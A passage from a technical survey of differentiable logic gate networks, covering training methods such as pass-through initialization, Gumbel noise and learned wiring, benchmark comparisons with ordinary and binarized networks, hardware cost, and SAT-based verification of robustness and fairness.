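To fix this, Petersen and colleagues (2024) start every unit close to a plain wire. They set the parameter of the pass-through gate "a" to 5 and the other 15 to 0, which gives "a" a probability of about 90%. Signals then cross many layers almost unchanged, and the gradient keeps about nine tenths of its size at each unit. After 15 layers, about a fifth of the gradient remains, compared with less than one part in ten billion before. A unit can still move to a more useful gate during training, but it may do so slowly, because a gate that starts with a probability of 0.6% also has a very small gradient. Rüttgers and colleagues describe this as a tension between keeping the gradient stable and letting the other gates learn.

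The same paper brought convolution to logic gate networks. The network slides a small tree of gates across the image instead of a grid of weights. A tree of depth two computes f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄)), where the four inputs come from random places in a small window. Training chooses f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the network uses the same three gates at every position. It then shrinks the image by taking the OR of each 2 × 2 block of outputs, so a wire into the next layer is 1 if the pattern occurred anywhere in that block.

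The CIFAR-10 networks built this way are 23 gate layers deep, and 15 of those layers are trainable. When Petersen and colleagues returned to random starting parameters in one of these networks, accuracy fell from 84.99% to 76.18% and training became unstable. Replacing the OR step with plain subsampling lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Both changes affect what an analyst would find in the netlist. Pass-through gates that remain after training are only wires, and logic synthesis removes them. Convolution puts many copies of each small tree into the circuit. If synthesis leaves the copies intact, an analyst needs to identify each tree only once, as with the repeated counters of a binarized layer. The larger models also contain hand-designed edge and curvature detectors between the pixels and the first learned layer. Some of their structure therefore comes from designers, as in ordinary hardware,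 and finding it wouldn't show that training produces modules by itself.

### Adding noise during training

Yousefi and colleagues make training resemble the finished network more closely. In each forward pass, they add random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to a unit's 16 parameters and use only the gate with the highest total. This selects each gate with its softmax probability, so the example unit would act as AND in 60% of passes. Selecting a single gate has no gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth blend of the gates instead, a method called a straight-through estimator.

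They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 12 layers of 256,000 units. The discretization gap shrank by 98%, and their network reached the ordinary network's best accuracy 4.5 times sooner in wall-clock time. The gap also stayed low at every depth they tried, from 6 to 12 layers. However, each run was limited to 48 hours on a graphics processor, and the ordinary network was still improving when the time ran out, so a longer run might have narrowed its gap.

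Their explanation for the improvement is that noise favours solutions that tolerate small changes. On average, the noisy loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus

(π² / 12τ²) × (total curvature of the loss)

where τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the blend concentrates on one gate. Minimising this sum steers training towards flat regions, where swapping a blend for its main gate does little harm. The approximation drops terms of order 1/τ³, which matter most when τ is small, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. In a comparison of temperatures, a network with τ = 0.25 came within 1% of its best accuracy after 440,000 steps, and one with τ = 1 took 918,000. The slower network ended about half a point more accurate. Noise without the straight-through estimator already narrowed the gap, and adding the estimator narrowed it further but slowed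 learning slightly.

Yousefi and colleagues also report that unused gates fell from 49.81% to 0.00%. They counted a unit as unused if its probability was spread over the 16 gates almost as evenly as in a freshly initialized unit. Such a unit stays in the circuit after hardening, and later gates may take its output as input, but its gate was probably determined more by the random initialization than by the data. In the ordinary 12-layer network, these units were concentrated in the early layers. Anyone reverse engineering that network would encounter thousands of gates that acquired no purpose in training.

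*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a low temperature in the forward pass, so that units behave almost like single gates, and a high temperature in the backward pass, so that every gate receives some gradient. Of the methods compared on CIFAR-10, this one used the 16 gate types most evenly. The even spread suggests that training explored a range of gates, but not that the selected gates were better.

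### Four parameters instead of sixteen

The 16 parameters are redundant because any blend reduces to a combination of 1, a, b and ab, so many different sets of probabilities describe the same unit. The formulas for the example unit, for instance, multiply out to 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.1ab.

This redundancy can make hardening pick the wrong gate. Rüttgers and colleagues give the example of a unit with probability 0.4 for "a", 0.3 for "b" and 0.3 for OR. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The nearest gate is OR, but hardening picks "a", which has the highest probability because the rest is split between "b" and OR.

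They replace the 16 parameters with the four entries of the truth table, each a number between 0 and 1:

output = (1−a)(1−b)t₀₀ + (1−a)b t₀₁ + a(1−b)t₁₀ + ab t₁₁

The first example unit has the entries 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and on inputs 0.9 and 0.8 the formula again gives 0.752. Hardening now rounds each entry to 0 or 1, which always selects the gate closest to the learned entries. An entry of 0.4 still becomes 0, so a discretization gap can remain, but the choice of gate no longer adds to it.

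On CIFAR-10, the four-parameter version needed a quarter of the memory and 8.5 times fewer training steps. It only partly solved the problem of fading gradients. With random starting values, the gradient after 40 layers was about 10^−16, which is better than 10^−34 but still too small to be useful, so deep networks also need the pass-through start. *LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) exploits the same redundancy while keeping all 16 parameters. It combines the probabilities into four coefficients, for 1, a, b and ab, and then evaluates the unit once instead of 16 times, which made training up to four times faster.

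### Learning the wiring

Under random wiring, a unit's two inputs are fixed before training. If combining them isn't useful, the best the unit can do is pass one of them on. Learned wiring uses softmax to select connections as well. Each input pin of a unit has a list of candidate wires and one parameter per candidate. During training, the pin receives an average of the wires' values, weighted by the softmax of those parameters. Afterwards, it keeps only the most probable wire, so the finished unit is still a gate with two inputs.

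Fojcik and colleagues compared fixed wiring with learned wiring, in which each pin's candidates were either all the wires of the previous layer or a random selection of between 2 and 128. On MNIST, fixed wiring was consistently the worst. A small random selection often did better than the full set, and the best network had 32 candidates per pin. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) matched a fixed-wiring network of 384,000 gates with a single layer of 8,000 gates whose wiring was learned.

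In a one-layer network, each of the 8,000 gates tests two pixels, and each digit's score is the number of its 800 tests that output 1. A person can easily read any one test, but it is hard to understand why 800 of them together recognise a seven, much as it is hard to understand a binarized neuron that counts hundreds of pixel conditions.

Learned wiring makes deep networks harder to train at first, because each input pin now receives a blend of wires, in addition to each unit being a blend of gates. With the usual learning rate of 0.01 and every connection trainable, Mommen and colleagues found that MNIST accuracy dropped from 98% with one layer to 15% with six, where guessing would give about 10%. Raising the learning rate tenfold helped most. They also applied the straight-through estimator to gates and connections, and removed the two constant gates from every layer but the last. Constant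 gates had become the most common choice in those layers, and they block information because their output doesn't depend on their inputs. With these changes, training remained stable up to ten layers.

The discretization gap then depended mainly on width. On MNIST it was at most 0.1 points with 8,000 gates per layer, but between 0.7 and 1.0 points with 1,000. Each gap is the difference between the best relaxed accuracy and the best hardened accuracy, even when the two occurred at different times in training. Yousefi and colleagues measure both at the same moment, so their gaps are not directly comparable with these.

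Training can also set the input thresholds. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a design by Chang Yue and Niraj Jha that learns thresholds, connections and gates together. On tabular data, this design was smaller and more accurate than the original method. The paper still lists the weakening of gradients through stacked relaxations as an open problem, and gives it as the reason for its own approach.

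### Hardening with the task in view

All these methods use a small change at hardening as the measure of success. Gerlach points out that a small change doesn't make the hardened circuit the best available one, and proves that the circuit can be far from the best even when every unit has nearly all its probability on one gate.

The proof uses a network whose output is a sum. Suppose the ideal output is 10 and the network has 1,000 units, each of which is the constant 1 with probability 1% and the constant 0 with probability 99%. The relaxed sum is exactly 10, so training has nothing left to improve. Hardening turns every unit into 0, so the sum becomes 0, although a circuit with ten 1s and 990 0s would have output exactly 10. With a million units, the same thing could happen even if each were 99.999% certain. The case is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee based on how confident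 the units are.

Gerlach then tested whether confidence predicts harm by fixing single units in CIFAR-10 networks to one gate and measuring the change in loss. The spread of a unit's gate probabilities only weakly predicted this change. A better predictor was the gradient at the unit's output multiplied by the change in output that hardening would cause. This estimate worked well for the most probable gate, which usually differs very little from the blend. It failed when used to search for a better gate, because it favoured gates that change the output a lot, and a gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of large changes.

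The resulting method, TaskFreeze, fixes a unit during training once the estimate has predicted a benefit several times in a row. On a compact convolutional network, it reached 66.25% after hardening, compared with 64.63% when all units were hardened at the end. But fixing every unit at once, partway through training, reached 66.41%. Gerlach concludes that exposing the network to discrete computation during training matters in itself, while carefully scheduling individual units brings no consistent gain.

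### Units with more inputs

Several related designs use lookup tables (LUTs) as units, which suit FPGAs because an FPGA's basic blocks are often six-input LUTs. The original training method can't train them because it needs one parameter for every possible function. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n inputs, which is 16 for two inputs, 65,536 for four and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six.

LogicNets avoids this by training a small neuron instead of a table. Mommen and colleagues describe each neuron as having ordinary weights but reading only a few low-precision inputs. After training, a program tries every input combination and records the outputs in a LUT. Two successors, PolyLUT and NeuraLUT, put more computation into the same table. PolyLUT uses a polynomial, and NeuraLUT uses a small network. Someone analyzing such a circuit sees only the finished tables, but each table records its unit's behavior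 exactly, however complicated the arithmetic that produced it.

Differentiable weightless networks train their lookup tables directly. The forward pass looks up an entry, as the finished circuit would. The backward pass estimates a gradient from how the output would change if input bits flipped. These networks also learn the connections between layers.

In *WARP-LUTs* (2025), Gerlach, Våge and colleagues describe a unit by its Walsh–Hadamard coefficients, which separate the effect of each input from the effects of combinations. With −1 and +1 in place of 0 and 1, a two-input unit computes the sign of

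c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

The coefficients −½, ½, ½ and ½ give AND, and 0, 0, 0 and −1 give XOR. Training replaces the sign function with a smooth function. On CIFAR-10, the resulting method was about as accurate as the original, with a quarter of the parameters, fewer steps, and about a third of the time per step. A four-input unit would need 16 coefficients instead of 65,536 parameters, but the experiments tested only two-input units.

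Mommen and colleagues trained six-input lookup tables (LUTs), with one parameter for each of the 64 entries. A network of these tables has fewer parts than one of two-input tables, but each part is harder to recognise because few of the functions it can hold have names. Hardening also reduces accuracy more. Although they gradually pushed the entries towards 0 or 1 during training, hardening lowered MNIST accuracy by 0.1 points in a one-layer network and 5.5 in a six-layer one when all connections were trainable. Two-input tables showed no such decline with depth, and the straight-through estimator didn't remove the decline for six-input tables.

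## Benchmark experiments: accuracy, size and training cost

In the best-known accuracy result for a logic gate network, Petersen and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network of 61 million gates that classified 86.29% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A binarized network in their comparison scored 86.28% but used 1.78 billion gates. Smaller logic gate networks in two later studies were less accurate. Fojcik and colleagues reached 60.98% with 256,000 gates, and *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.28%.

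Ordinary networks remain more accurate. ResNet-20, a small image classifier from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), scores 91.25% on the same task with only 270,000 weights. However, the number of weights is not comparable to the number of gates. ResNet-20 performs about 41 million multiplications per image, and Petersen and colleagues estimate that one floating-point operation takes more than 1,000 gates. As a netlist, ResNet-20 would therefore have more than 40 billion gates, over 600 times as many as the logic gate network.

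Petersen and colleagues trained their three largest CIFAR-10 models, including the 86.29% network, on the class scores of an ordinary neural network, and gave them inputs processed by the hand-designed edge and curvature detectors. Their largest model that used neither method had 3.08 million gates and scored 71.01%.

### Side by side with ordinary networks

*From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared logic gate networks, with six layers of 64,000 gates, to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), ordinary networks in which every neuron reads the whole previous layer. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared a translator built from gates with small ordinary networks, including a GRU, a standard network for sequences. It measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference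 translation.

| Task | Logic gate network | Gates | Score | Ordinary network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Fojcik and colleagues, 2025 | 32,000 | 98.95% | MLP, 2.9 million weights | 98.27% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Brändle and colleagues, 2025 | 384,000 | 50.88% | MLP, 11.5 million weights | 49.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Petersen and colleagues, 2024 | 61 million | 86.29% | ResNet-20, 0.27 million weights | 91.25% |
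| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Brändle and colleagues, 2025 | 384,000 | 22.54% | MLP, 11.6 million weights | 22.77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | Park and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated | 13.35% | Convolutional networks | Usually over 50% |
| English to German | Bührer and colleagues, 2025 | 1.53 million, plus word codes | 4.39 BLEU | GRU, 9.0 million weights | 5.41 BLEU |

Gate networks match MLPs on these small images but are less accurate than convolutional networks. An MLP is a weak baseline on photographs because its structure doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. The MNIST row also somewhat favours the gate networks, since Fojcik and colleagues trained on ten distorted copies of the dataset, while the MLP was trained only on the original images.

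Much of the recent progress on small tasks comes from learned wiring. With one layer of 8,000 gates and the same distorted training images, Fojcik and colleagues got 91.48% accuracy on MNIST with random wiring and 98.45% with learned wiring. On CIFAR-10, their network of 256,000 gates was about as accurate as the original design with 1.28 million gates, which scored 60.78%.

### More classes

Most early experiments used ten classes, partly because the output layer seemed to need thousands of gates per class. Brändle and colleagues tested whether it did, using synthetic data that let them choose the number of classes. Each example was a string of 784 bits. Its class determined between 5 and 40 of those bits, and the rest were random.

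The MLP's accuracy stayed above 86% up to 100 classes and fell to about 50% at 1,000 to 2,000 classes. In that higher range, a network with 256,000 gates per layer was more accurate than the MLP, even with only 32 output gates per class. Enlarging the layers before the output layer helped, but changing the size of the output layer made little difference, so it was not the bottleneck that earlier researchers had feared.

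These data suit logic gates unusually well, because exact values of particular bits define each class and a gate can test such values directly. Results were different for the photographs in ImageNet-32, a version of the large ImageNet collection shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The gate network came close to the MLP up to 100 classes. With more classes, no version of the gate network matched the MLP, and doubling the layers to 512,000 gates brought no significant improvement.

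Brändle and colleagues suggest that each output depends on too little of the image. After six layers, only 64 input bits can affect an output, which is 0.7% of a photograph's input, compared with 8% in the synthetic data. More layers would let each output depend on more of the image, but deep networks are harder to train.

Results on handwriting fell between these extremes. On a mixture of character sets with 67 classes, the flat gate network scored 83.42% and the MLP 83.53%, while a convolutional gate network reached 88.29%. These scores depended heavily on the temperature τ, the constant that divides each class's vote count during training. Reducing τ from 10 to 1 lowered the flat network's accuracy from 83.42% to 56.78%. On the MNIST digits, a low τ also left many output gates stuck at 0 or 1, or switching in step with one another, so many outputs added little to the decision.

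### Wider networks

Park and colleagues studied the effect of widening a convolutional gate network. They define width as the number of kernels in the first convolutional layer, and later layers grow in proportion. A kernel is a small tree of gates that the network slides across the image. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the standard design levelled off as they added kernels.

To find out why, they measured how much the kernels in a layer differ. Each kernel is a tree of seven gates. For two kernels, they compare the gates at matching positions and count the truth-table rows on which the gates disagree. XOR and OR disagree on one row, for example, and XOR and AND on three. The diversity score adds up these disagreements over the seven gates, then averages over all pairs of kernels in a layer and over all convolutional layers. It fell steadily with width:

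| Width | Diversity, standard design | Diversity with routing |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.05 | – |
| 256 | 2.50 | 4.61 |
| 384 | 2.05 | 4.78 |
| 512 | 1.86 | 4.89 |

Seven gates have 28 truth-table rows in total, and two kernels with randomly chosen gates would disagree on 14 of them on average. A score of 1.86 means that most pairs of kernels have nearly the same gates in the same positions.

Park and colleagues call this redundancy, but their measure ignores wiring. Two trees with identical gates compute different functions if they read different pixels or channels, as they normally do under random wiring. The low score shows that training keeps reusing a few gate patterns, but the kernels' outputs may still differ. Repeated patterns could even help an analyst, who would have fewer kinds of tree to learn.

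To address this, they divide the kernels into groups and use a small circuit of gates, the router, to pick one group for each image. In a smaller version, the router picks only the first level of gates in each tree, and all groups share the rest. This reduced the parameters in the routed layer by 21–32% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.15 points.

At a width of 576, the standard design scored 68.56% on CIFAR-10, and the routed version, which uses fewer resources, scored 70.28%. A router with random, untrained gates scored 69.35%, so nearly half of the gain came from having groups and the rest from learning how to choose between them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes where guessing would score 0.5%, routing raised accuracy from 10.55% to 13.35%.

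Width alone probably doesn't explain the levelling off. Petersen and colleagues reached 71.01% at a width of 256, less than half the width of Park and colleagues' best network, and 80.17% at 512 with the ordinary network as teacher and the hand-designed detectors. A different training recipe and better inputs can evidently raise the accuracy limit. But Petersen and colleagues also saw diminishing returns when they went from 28.9 million to 61 million gates, which raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

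In the width study, Park and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 62.46% on CIFAR-100, meaning that the network's first choice among 100 classes was right that often. This result is hard to believe as it stands. Their network did barely better on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, and Brändle and colleagues got at most 30.96% on CIFAR-100 with a similar convolutional design. Park and colleagues used finer input coding on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 and added fixed feature detectors, but these changes seem too small to double the accuracy. The figure is a poor basis for comparison until someone explains the discrepancy.

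Extra depth hasn't solved the problem either. Park and colleagues saw no gain from deeper networks. When Rüttgers and colleagues made the original flat design 20 times deeper, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 levelled off at about 28%. Networks using their four-parameter gates were more accurate, but also stopped improving beyond a certain depth.

The researchers suspect that the fixed random wiring limits the gate network's accuracy. Finer brightness thresholds improved an ordinary convolutional network but not the gate network, which suggests that random connections can't use the order of the thermometer bits. The networks also did much better on training images than on new ones, and standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't help.

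### Translating with gates

Bührer and colleagues tested whether logic gates can process sequences. Their network reads an English sentence one word at a time and updates a set of bits after each word. A second group of gates then produces the German sentence, also word by word. The same gates run at every step, much as a hardware circuit reuses its logic on each clock cycle.

During training, the relaxed gate network scored 5.00 BLEU, between a plain recurrent network (4.59) and a GRU (5.41). A small Transformer scored 5.98. Hardening the gate network lowered its score to 4.39, below all three other models, and reduced the share of words it predicted correctly from 30.9% to 27.7%.

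All of these scores are very low. The original Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), with far more training and longer sentences. Bührer and colleagues limited sentences to 16 words and the vocabulary to 16,000. The experiment shows that recurrent gate networks can be competitive with tiny ordinary recurrent networks, but it provides little evidence about whether they could produce useful translations.

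The hardened translator has 1.53 million gates, compared with 4.9 million weights in the GRU outside its word table. The translator also has a word table of 16.4 million bits, which holds a 1,024-bit code for each word. These codes were learned in training along with the gates, and an analyst would have to interpret them before making sense of the gates that take them as input.

The gate network did much better in a memory test, where it had to repeat the word it had read a given number of positions earlier. At a distance of four words, it was over 97% accurate, while both recurrent networks were below 55%. At twelve words, it was 64.6% accurate, compared with 28.1% for the GRU. This is probably because a pass-through gate copies a bit exactly from one step to the next, whereas an ordinary recurrent network stores a continuous value that can drift.

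### What training costs

The clearest disadvantage of gate networks is their training time. Petersen and colleagues report that an original flat network of 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on an A6000 graphics processor. Their convolutional software is up to 200 times faster per gate, but the 28.9-million-gate model still took 30 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, and training takes many passes. Ordinary networks can train much faster. Keller Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports that result for a convolutional network.

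The relaxation increases the memory needed for training, because it stores 16 parameters of 32 bits each, or 512 bits, for every gate. Sparse wiring also slows training, because it makes graphics processors fetch values from scattered places in memory, whereas they are fastest at multiplying large, regular matrices. Fojcik and colleagues found that layers with every possible connection often trained faster than layers with a short list of candidate connections, although the dense layers do far more arithmetic.

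Small networks are now quick to train. Fojcik and colleagues trained a network of 8,000 gates on MNIST in 4.3 minutes and one of 32,000 gates in 57 minutes, both on a workstation graphics processor. Their largest CIFAR-10 network took 108 minutes on an H200, a data-centre processor. The translator took about seven hours to train on a consumer graphics card.

The four-parameter gates of Rüttgers and colleagues reduce the number of training steps far more than the time per step. The backward pass ran 1.86 times faster with one image at a time, but this advantage shrank with the large batches normally used, because intermediate values then take up most of the memory.

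### What the finished circuit saves

Logic gate networks take a lot of computation to train, but their inference is very fast. On an FPGA, Petersen and colleagues' 16-million-gate network classified a CIFAR-10 image in 24 nanoseconds, with 80.17% accuracy. The binarized design FINN took 45.6 microseconds, about 1,900 times as long, with 80.10% accuracy. Petersen and colleagues didn't put their two larger networks on a chip, so the speed of the 86.29% model is unknown.

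The speed advantage of logic gate networks depends on the hardware. Fojcik and colleagues ran an 8,000-gate classifier for pictures of clothing on three platforms. It processed 33 million images per second on an FPGA, 826,000 on a graphics processor and 4,800 on a single CPU thread. They also sent networks of 6,000 and 8,000 gates to chip factories, but haven't published measurements from the finished chips.

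The most detailed energy figures come from a simulation. In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) laid out an MNIST network for a 130-nanometre manufacturing process, an old technology with open design files. With about 97% accuracy, it would classify 41.8 million images per second on 83.88 milliwatts, or 2.0 nanojoules per image. (Their comparison table gives 352 picojoules instead, which doesn't fit the stated power and speed.) The same table includes a commercial chip for ordinary convolutional networks that is 99.6% accurate but uses 1.1 microjoules per image, about 550 times the 2.0 nanojoules. The most accurate MNIST gate network of Petersen and colleagues comes within a quarter of a point of that chip's accuracy, reaching 99.35% with 1.27 million gates.

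Fieldhouse and Tang also made the choice of gates during training depend on chip area as well as the task. An XOR gate has twice the area of a NAND gate in their manufacturing process, so they added a penalty for the expected area of each unit. This reduced the area of an MNIST network by 35% and its accuracy from 98.04% to 97.66%. On CIFAR-10, area fell by 25% and accuracy by 1.25 percentage points.

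Published gate counts are not always comparable, because some leave out the counters that add up the votes. Fojcik and colleagues' 8,000-gate MNIST network uses 14,076 of the FPGA's lookup tables, of which the learned gates take up 3,491 and the counters take up the rest. Petersen and colleagues include the counters in their gate counts. Logic synthesis reduced their largest MNIST network from 3.2 million trained gates to about 698,000, and counting the votes accounts for most of the other 570,000 or so gates in the published total. A large part of such a netlist is therefore ordinary arithmetic designed by humans, which an analyst could recognise and set aside.

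### Binarized and low-bit networks at larger scale

Binarized networks have reached much higher accuracy than logic gate networks, but they are larger. The most accurate binarized network in Petersen and colleagues' comparison reaches about 91% on CIFAR-10 but needs 87.4 billion gates.

Binarized networks have made steady progress on full-size ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) binarized a ResNet-18 and got 51.2% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the original. ReActNet (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reached 69.4%, within about three points of its real-valued counterpart, and BNext (Guo, Bethge and colleagues, 2022) reached 80.57%. No logic gate network has reached a comparable accuracy.

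These binarized networks are only partly binary, since their first and last layers and their shortcuts usually stay in higher precision. Petersen and colleagues therefore left those with real-valued shortcuts out of their gate comparison. Each floating-point operation takes more than 1,000 gates, so the shortcuts would make up most of the circuit, and rounding them to a few bits usually lowers accuracy considerably.

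Language models described as "1-bit" are even further from Boolean circuits. The best-known, BitNet b1.58, has weights of −1, 0 or +1. In 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues released a version with 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that performs about as well as ordinary open models of similar size. But its activations are 8-bit integers, so each non-zero weight requires adding or subtracting an 8-bit number. This takes about 40 gates in the simplest circuit, compared with five in a binarized neuron. The attention layers also multiply activations by one another, and the word table stays in higher precision.

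A netlist of such a model would contain tens of billions of gates, and its wires would carry the digits of numbers rather than separate yes-or-no signals. Restricting weights to a few values reduces the memory and computation a model needs, but it doesn't give the model's activations a simple meaning.

### Learning circuits under a size limit

All these experiments started from a neural network design and then counted gates. *Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Neto and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2020 contest that set the gate limit first. The organisers gave ten teams a few thousand input–output examples of each of 100 Boolean functions. The teams had to submit circuits of at most 5,000 two-input AND gates, and inverters didn't count towards the limit. The organisers then scored the circuits on examples the teams hadn't seen. Some functions were pieces of arithmetic, such as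 one output bit of an adder or multiplier. Others were symmetric functions, pieces of existing circuits, or image tasks that separated one group of MNIST or CIFAR-10 classes from another.

No single method was best on every function. Teams used decision trees, random forests (which combine the votes of many trees), networks of lookup tables, small neural networks and classical logic minimisation. They converted the results to gates and trimmed any circuit that was too large. The winning team tried several of these methods on each function and kept the best circuit. Its circuits averaged about 89% accuracy on unseen examples and about 2,500 gates.

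The strongest entries also checked whether the examples fitted a known function, such as an adder or a comparator. If the examples fitted, the team could submit a standard circuit for that function, which is small and correct on every input. A statistical learner may need thousands of gates to approximate the same function and still get unseen cases wrong. Hardware engineers do something similar when they match a group of gates against a library, but the teams had only examples to work from.

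Size and generalization were only loosely related. One team used shallow decision trees and averaged about 80% accuracy with roughly 140 gates. Taking the best circuit for each function from any team gave an average accuracy of 91% with about 1,100 gates, less than half the winner's average size. Accepting two points less accuracy halved the number of gates again. The last few points of accuracy account for a large share of the gates, so a slightly less accurate circuit may be better for someone who wants one that people can read.

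## Solver experiments: what can be proved about these networks

A SAT solver can sometimes rule out a network's failure on inputs that nobody has tested. An engineer writes the network as a formula and adds the negation of the property to be proved. The solver then searches for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. Any assignment it finds gives a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. If no such assignment exists, the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the property for every input the formula allows.

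### From gates to a proof

A two-input gate needs at most four clauses, because each clause can exclude one wrong row of the truth table. For a gate with inputs a and b and output c, the clauses are:

```
c = a AND b                  c = a XOR b

(NOT c OR a)                 (NOT c OR a OR b)
(NOT c OR b)                 (NOT c OR NOT a OR NOT b)
(c OR NOT a OR NOT b)        (c OR NOT a OR b)
                             (c OR a OR NOT b)
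```

The multiplexer from the start has g1 = s AND a, g2 = b AND (NOT s), and out = g1 OR g2. To prove that the output is never 1 when a and b are both 0, the engineer adds the clauses out, NOT a, and NOT b, which together describe a counterexample. Since a and b are false, the clauses (NOT g1 OR a) and (NOT g2 OR b) force g1 and g2 to be false. The clause (NOT out OR g1 OR g2) then has no true literal, so no assignment satisfies all the clauses and the property holds.

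Unit propagation alone finishes this proof. On larger formulas the solver also has to guess values. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that excludes that combination.

### Binarized networks

The first experiments tested local robustness, the property that small changes to a given image never change its label. Narodytska and colleagues used their network of 500 hidden neurons and let every pixel change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. They chose 200 correctly classified images from each of three versions of MNIST and gave the solver five minutes per image. With changes of one level on the plain digits, the solver reached an answer for 180 images, in 77 seconds on average. On digits with a photograph in the background, it proved 138 of the 200 images robust at one level but only 3 at five levels. It ran out of time on nearly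 half of the images at five levels.

Splitting the network after its first layer often made this faster. One solver call finds a pattern of first-layer outputs that an altered image could produce, and another checks whether the remaining layers turn that pattern into a wrong label. If they don't, the solver identifies which bits of the pattern prevent the wrong label and excludes every pattern that shares them. On rotated digits, this raised the number of settled images from 179 to 197 and cut the average time from 57 to 14 seconds.

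Jia and Rinard got much larger gains. Their solver, which handles each neuron's count directly, was over a hundred times faster than an unmodified one. They also trained networks to be easy to verify, first by removing weights evenly across layers. Two small convolutional networks for MNIST had about the same accuracy and the same overall share of zero weights, but in one of them the zeros were concentrated in a single layer. The solver took 756 seconds per image on that network and 0.002 seconds on the one with evenly spread zeros.

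The other change was a training penalty that lowers the neurons' thresholds. If a neuron outputs 1 only when at most three of its literals are true, the solver can set the output to 0 as soon as it finds a fourth true literal. In a larger MNIST network, the penalty reduced the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 98.9% to 96.3% on MNIST and from 53.9% to 35.2% on CIFAR-10.

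Jia and Rinard then compared their larger binarized networks with published results for ordinary networks of the same architecture. "Proved robust" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Task and allowed change | Seconds per image, binarized / ordinary | Proved robust, binarized / ordinary | Plain accuracy, binarized / ordinary |
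|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 / 157 | 91.7% / 95.6% | 97.5% / 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 / 204 | 77.6% / 59.6% | 96.4% / 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 / 366 | 30.5% / 41.4% | 47.4% / 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 / 422 | 22.6% / 19.8% | 35.0% / 42.8% |

The ordinary network's score in the second row is low partly because the verifier ran out of time on 24% of the images. The binarized networks were over a thousand times faster to verify, but they were less accurate on every task. The speed came partly from the special training, without which Jia and Rinard's binarized networks took far longer to verify. They note that binarized networks had previously been even harder to verify than ordinary ones.

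### Checked proofs and counts

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, because a bug in the solver could produce it. Yang and colleagues' solver therefore writes a log that lists, for each new clause, the earlier clauses or neurons that imply it. A separate, formally verified program checks the log.

The output y of the earlier example neuron is true when at least three of x1, NOT x2, x3, x4 and NOT x5 are true. The solver may derive the clause (NOT x1 OR NOT x3 OR NOT x4 OR y), and the checker confirms it by counting the three true literals that force y to be true. During development, this checking exposed an error in which the solver sometimes reversed the literals of a neuron whose output was false but kept tracking the old versions, and so derived wrong conclusions.

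Yang and colleagues tested the system on 960 robustness questions about binarized networks of various sizes. Without proof logging, the solver answered each within 75 seconds. 125 were unsatisfiable, so in the other 835 cases some allowed change altered the network's answer. With logging, the solver settled all 125 within a limit of 500 seconds, and the checker confirmed 124. A standard solver working on the expanded CNF formulas settled 77.

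When most answers are "yes, a bad input exists", it is more useful to know how many bad inputs exist. The counter adds random XOR constraints, each requiring a random selection of bits to contain an odd (or an even) number of 1s. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining bad inputs. If 37 are left after ten constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2^10, or about 38,000. The settings in this test guaranteed at least an 80% chance that the estimate was within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The system produced checked counts for 827 of the 960 questions, while the CNF-based version produced 41.

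### Logic gate networks: every pair of inputs

All these results concern one image at a time. A global property covers every pair of similar inputs. Its simplest form, that similar inputs always get the same label, is false for any useful classifier, because any two inputs with different labels are connected by a chain of small changes, and the label has to switch somewhere along it. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes this argument and supports it with tests on 13 binarized networks of 4,804 to 6,244 neurons.

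Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, avoid the problem by checking only confident decisions. They define confidence as the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output layer, so 90 votes against 60 gives 0.6. The property holds if, whenever the network labels one person with confidence above a threshold κ, it gives every similar person the same label. For fairness, "similar" means that the two people differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. For robustness, it means that each numerical attribute may differ by up to ε steps of its thermometer code, while categories such as occupation stay the same.

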